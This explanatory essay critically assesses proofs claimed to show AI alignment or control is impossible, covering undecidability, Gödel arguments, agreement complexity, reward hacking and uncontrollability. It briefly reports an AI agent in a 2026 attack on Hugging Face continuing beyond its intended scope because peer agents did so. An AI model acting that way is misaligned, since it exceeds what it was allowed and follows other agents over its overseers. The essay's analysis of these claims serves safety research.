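Every safety case would fail if someone proved that no capable system can be safe. Undecidability theorems do not prove this, because they concern what a checker can decide about systems. A proof would have to show that, within a realistic class, every system with a stated ability violates a stated safety property often enough to matter.

A proof that a safety goal cannot be reached has to specify an ability the program must have, because a program that does nothing is harmless. In the toy example, if outputting 13 is unsafe, no program that correctly adds every pair of whole numbers is safe, because 6 + 7 = 13.

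How much that matters depends on how people use the program. If they add two random digits from 0 to 9, 6 of the 100 possible pairs give 13. If they add two random numbers below a billion, only 14 of the 10¹⁸ possible pairs do. A computer adding a billion such pairs a second would take more than two years on average to hit one. A small change to the required ability also removes the impossibility. A program that replies "no answer" when the sum is 13 and adds every other pair is safe and almost as useful. A theorem about programs that never decline a question therefore matters only if people need such programs.

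### Accurate, trusted and as good as any human

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. The system receives instances of some task, and either solves each one or answers "don't know". They define the properties as follows:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. "Don't know" does not count as wrong.
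- A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Take the task of deciding whether a program always stops. Let A be a system that always produces one of the answers "always stops", "does not always stop" and "don't know", and write this program:

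```
contrary:
    if A(contrary) is "always stops":
        loop for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

1. If A answered "always stops", contrary would loop for ever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since A gives some other answer, contrary stops. "Does not always stop" would also be wrong, so A has to answer "don't know".
3. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that contrary always stops. That person has a solution and A does not, so A does not reason at human level.

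This is close to the argument about flip, with a checker that may answer "unknown". It adds trust, which gives a human the premise needed to finish the proof.

A might also run forever or answer at random. To cover such systems, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that takes two inputs, a program p and a supposed record of A's run on p. It first checks the record step by step, which takes a finite time even if A might never finish. If the record is genuine and ends with the answer that p always stops, the program runs p on the same two inputs and returns the negation of the result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it runs p only when p always stops. Suppose a genuine record showed A giving the right answer about this program. Given itself and that record as inputs, the program would have to return the negation of its own output, which is impossible.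 So A can never give the right answer about this program, whatever random choices it makes.

The result also holds when computing time is limited. For any limit of T steps, one can write a program that calls A to check whether the program itself will stop within T steps, and that stops as soon as A answers "no". If A answered "no" in much less than T steps, it would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore run for nearly T steps or answer "don't know", although a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not stop within T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding paths through networks, and for deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also consider a weaker accuracy requirement, under which the frequency with which A answers "stops" must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability. Even then, there is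 a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which A, if it always finishes, always answers "don't know".

The theorem is correct and has roughly the required form, since it shows that no system with a certain ability can be both accurate and trusted. But the ability is defined so strictly that a system lacks it if it fails on a single contrived question.

By the definition above, humans do not reason at human level either. Suppose a lamp lights up if Alice predicts that it will stay dark, and stays dark otherwise. Either prediction would be wrong, so she can avoid a mistake only by declining to answer. The lamp then stays dark, as anyone who trusted her not to make a mistake could have predicted. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they mean to show only that people can solve some instances that the system cannot, not that humans are superior. That is true, but people can also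 solve some instances that Alice cannot.

The human's advantage over A is also smaller than it looks. The proof establishes that contrary stops if A is accurate, and A could print that conditional statement without making a mistake. To conclude that contrary stops, the human must also trust that A is accurate, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that trust. Panigrahy and Sharan allow the trust to be based on tests. If the tests were misleading and A does answer "always stops", contrary loops for ever and the human is wrong.

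A system loses nothing by answering "don't know" about contrary, because the program has no use and anyone who wants to know whether it stops can run it. The loss could matter if a model had to check software that calls the same model, and Panigrahy and Sharan think such calls may not be implausible for general-purpose systems. However, useful software has no reason to wait for a verdict on itself and then do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan also accept that an accurate, trusted system could solve "a vast number of interesting instances", and their theorem doesn't show how often it would have to abstain.

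### Are minds exempt from Gödel's theorem?

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in 1989. The argument starts from the assumption that some machine can prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. The machine's theorems form a theory T. The program seek searches T for a proof about itself, and T cannot prove that seek never stops. But the mathematician can see that seek never stops, so she knows something the machine cannot prove, which contradicts the assumption.

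The standard objection is that she has shown only that seek never stops *if T is consistent*, and T can prove that too. To drop the "if", she must know that T is consistent. By assumption, T contains all of her mathematical reasoning, so she would have to establish that her own reasoning is consistent. Nobody knows how to do that. Expert confidence is not enough. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege with a contradiction in the system on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic. Panigrahy and Sharan trace the objection to a 1950 paper by Turing.

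Their own theorem avoids this objection because it assumes the system is accurate. It therefore does not show that minds can do something machines cannot. A second machine that trusted A could reach the same conclusion about contrary as a human could.

### The cost of agreeing on everything

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. Its model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of affairs a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the actual one. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability of more than 1 − δ.

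For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of reaching agreement has to exchange at least about

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The formula has a natural reading. Agreement on one objective may be no help with another, the number of pairs of agents grows roughly as N², and stating a number to within ε takes about log(1/ε) bits.

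This minimum is often small. Leaving aside a constant factor, ten agents with five objectives and a tolerance of 1% need about 3,300 bits, equivalent to about 415 characters of ordinary text. With a million objectives, they would need about 83 megabytes. The number of bits becomes impractically large only if the number of objectives does. For example, a separate objective for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts would mean 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, objectives. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this follows only if human values are that numerous and that unrelated.

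Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement. It deals with each objective in two stages:

1. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs could have come from a shared starting point. Each surprising message lets some agent distinguish states that it could not tell apart before. With D possible states, this can happen fewer than D times per agent, and about N messages at most pass between one surprise and the next. The first stage therefore takes at most about N² × D messages.
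2. The agents adopt the shared starting point and continue. Their estimates now move up and down at random in steps of about ε. Since the estimates have to stay between 0 and 1, this cannot go on for much more than 1/ε² steps. The number of agents and the permitted chance of failure add further factors.

The total is at most about M × N² × D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For a restricted class of methods, in which no message changes the probabilities too abruptly, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows as M × N² × D. The upper bound can still be far larger than the lower bound because of its second term. With ten agents, five objectives, and ε and δ both 1%, that term alone is about 10¹⁷.

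Agents with limited computing power may take far longer to agree. In an example with only two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's formula gives an operation count about 19 trillion digits long. This figure is an upper limit for one method, so it does not show that agreement has to take that long.

Nayebi proves a lower bound on the number of samples needed by agents that learn by sampling. If the agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they may need about as many samples as it takes to encounter that state, which is about a billion for a state with a probability of one in a billion. Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is "globally inevitable". The bound shows that sampling can miss rare states, much as black-box testing can. It does not apply to people who can read the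 definition of the objective and look for problems directly, and it does not show that a system will exploit the states that sampling missed. Still, rarity would be little protection against a system that actively searched for high scores.

Agreement is also different from safety. Two people can disagree about how polite an answer should be while both refusing to let the system help build a bomb, and a group can agree on something harmful. Nayebi's theorem shows how much work it takes to agree about everything, and Nayebi recommends agreeing instead on a short list of objectives and concentrating on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous. Nayebi has since proposed such a list for corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, and describes the overall outlook as "cautious optimism".

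### From unpredictable to misaligned

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, make a much stronger claim. They write that perfect alignment is "mathematically unattainable" for sufficiently general AI. Their preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues for this in five steps:

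1. A generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements are unprovable in the formal framework within which it operates. When the system encounters one, it has to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which may lead to unpredictable results.
3. Anything that constrains the system is another formal framework with unprovable statements of its own, so no finite series of controls can guarantee alignment.
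4. No algorithm can determine, for every AI agent, whether its outputs eventually settle down.
5. Steering an AI system's behaviour is therefore impossible too.

The argument from Gödel's theorem is unconvincing because a system does not have to act on every statement it cannot prove. A chess program can play without determining whether set theory is consistent. A filter that blocks the output 13 works without proving anything about the model behind it, so it does not matter which statements about the model are unprovable.

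Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues correctly claim that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent's outputs settle down. For any Turing machine M and input x, they describe an agent that runs M on x in the background. Its outputs become constant if M stops and keep changing otherwise, so an algorithm that could always tell which happens would solve the halting problem. But they then extend this result from the agents they constructed to "any LLM AI agent", although the question is easy to answer for many agents, such as one that always answers "12".

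The argument's final step, from the impossibility of predicting an agent to the impossibility of steering it, fails even for the agents constructed in the proof. A developer can freeze such an agent after 1,000 updates, so that from then on it always gives the same output to the same input. Its outputs have then settled down, whether or not M ever stops. The developer can therefore make the outputs settle down, even though no algorithm can predict in general whether they will. Settling down is the property the proof is about, though it is not the same as alignment, since an agent can settle on harmful answers.

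Undecidability counts against the claim that misalignment is inevitable. If every agent in a class were misaligned, a checker could always answer "misaligned" and be right, so the question would be decidable for that class. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude more reasonably from undecidability that developers should build alignment into a system's design.

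In their preprint, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend accepting misalignment and relying on varied, competing agents to keep one another in check. But if people could not steer AI agents, they could not steer the competition between them either. The researchers also argue that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. This would require the agents to become harmful more or less independently, which is doubtful for models trained on similar text.

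*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives evidence of agents following one another. It quotes an agent that took part in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue".

The experiments in the published paper test how easily other speakers can influence language models, not whether misalignment is inevitable. The team ran ten debates among models, which produced 1,029 comments, and had some participants argue for provocative positions. Models with openly available parameters shifted their stated opinions more often than commercial ones did.

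Großmann also argues that alignment is "not solvable", but means that nobody can give a general guarantee for open-ended use. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and that worst-case theorems do not make every restricted system hard to verify. A separate argument in the paper does concern the goal itself, and holds that even if all AI systems were aligned, they could still do harm together, for instance through competition or feedback between them. This is a good reason not to treat the alignment of individual systems as sufficient, but it does not prove that groups of aligned systems must cause harm.

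### Five kinds of limit

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems in their survey into five categories according to what causes the impossibility:

| Category | Cause of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | proofs and algorithms cannot reach every truth | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | different causes produce the same observations | behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants |
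| Induction | limited experience fits many explanations | averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | aims conflict with one another | no voting method meets a short list of reasonable conditions |
| Intractability | the task takes too much time or memory | some functions need far larger neural networks if the network has few layers |

They conclude that results in the first category "deny 100%-guarantees for security", which does not rule out a claim that a system fails less than once in a million uses.

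The survey's "uncontrollability" result is that humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark its proof as holding only "under degenerate conditions". The proof concerns explicit control, in which a system takes every order literally, and it relies on self-referential orders such as "Disobey this order", which nobody can obey. They point out that the same proof would make humans uncontrollable and would even rule out self-control. Yet people do direct one another, mostly because nobody needs to give such orders. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether other forms of control are possible, such as control of a system that uses common sense or tries to work out what people intend.

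A proof that two possibilities cannot be told apart can rule out a whole method of reaching a goal. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what people want only by watching them. A chess player who keeps losing may be a poor player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose. Every game is consistent with both explanations, so watching more games does not help. According to a theorem in the survey, even preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to separate people's wishes from their skill in pursuing them. The system needs an extra assumption, such as that people who enter tournaments usually want to win, which is often reasonable but may be wrong in some cases.

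Tradeoffs come closest to the required form. Suppose three people rank three policies:

- Ann prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A and A to B.

Three people may rank policies A, B and C so that two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy a system then chooses, a majority would rather have another one. So no system that must choose a policy can always satisfy the majority in this sense, however intelligent it is. The proof specifies an ability and a goal, and we can also calculate how often the problem arises. If three people rank three policies at random, the majority preferences form such a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6%. Real preferences are not random, so the true rate may be very different.

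Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 extends this kind of conflict to a wide range of voting methods. It is an obstacle for any system meant to do "what people want", but also for governments. Societies cope by accepting voting methods that violate one of Arrow's conditions, and the theorem does not imply that the results are catastrophic. It also does not apply to systems that do not have to combine rankings, such as one that only translates documents.

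### The case for looking for a proof

Some writers on AI safety think that researchers should investigate whether controlling very capable AI is impossible before investing much more in trying to control it. They compare the problem to perpetual motion, which inventors pursued for centuries. Two decades of work on control have brought only partial solutions. Researchers cannot safely settle the question by building such a system, because a failure might kill everyone. Since funders have already spent tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists, spending a few million to test the opposite assumption would be a sensible hedge.

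Brcic and Yampolskiy give a more modest reason, which is that knowing what is impossible helps researchers direct their efforts even before they know what the solution looks like. They would rather safety research start from the hypothesised limits of AI and work back to present technology than try to keep up with each new system.

One proposed proof has two parts. The first is about control in general. To keep its effects safe, a system has to detect and model what is happening around it, simulate the consequences of its actions, compare these with a standard, and correct any deviation. Each task has limits, and the errors accumulate. The second part is about machinery that makes its own replacement parts without human help. Parts whose side effects help produce more parts of the same kind would become more common over time. Electronic hardware needs very different conditions from human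 bodies. Melting silicon, for example, takes more than 1,400°C. The machinery would therefore gradually change the planet until people could no longer live there.

The conclusion of this argument is of the right kind, since it specifies a class of systems, an ability and a harm. But the argument does not quantify how much control safety requires or how much any method can provide. Incomplete control can be sufficient. For example, a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady even though it cannot track the molecules in the room. A proof would have to show that safety requires more control than any method can provide, and a list of ways in which control is imperfect does not show this.

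The second part of the argument also depends on numbers, because selection can act on the components only if they vary and pass on their variations. Engineers can copy digital designs very precisely, and a 256-bit checksum has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of missing a random copying error. Physical wear and deliberate redesign would still produce some variation. Whether this would be enough for selection to overpower every attempt at correction is partly an empirical question, so definitions and logic alone can't settle it.

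Twenty years without a solution is weak evidence of impossibility. Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5), but an online group did so 34 years later. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law supported by an enormous amount of evidence, and not because inventors kept failing. No comparable law rules out safe AI. But people sometimes have to decide before a proof is available. In 1775, the French Academy stopped reviewing both trisections and perpetual-motion machines. It was right about both, decades before Wantzel's proof and before physicists had formulated the conservation of energy.

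Searching for a proof may be worthwhile even if it fails, as when Lynch and her colleagues found a better algorithm for mutual exclusion. A successful proof would also be useful, because its assumptions would show developers which ability to leave out. For instance, a theorem about machinery that makes its own parts would not apply to an AI system that depends on people for its chips and electricity.
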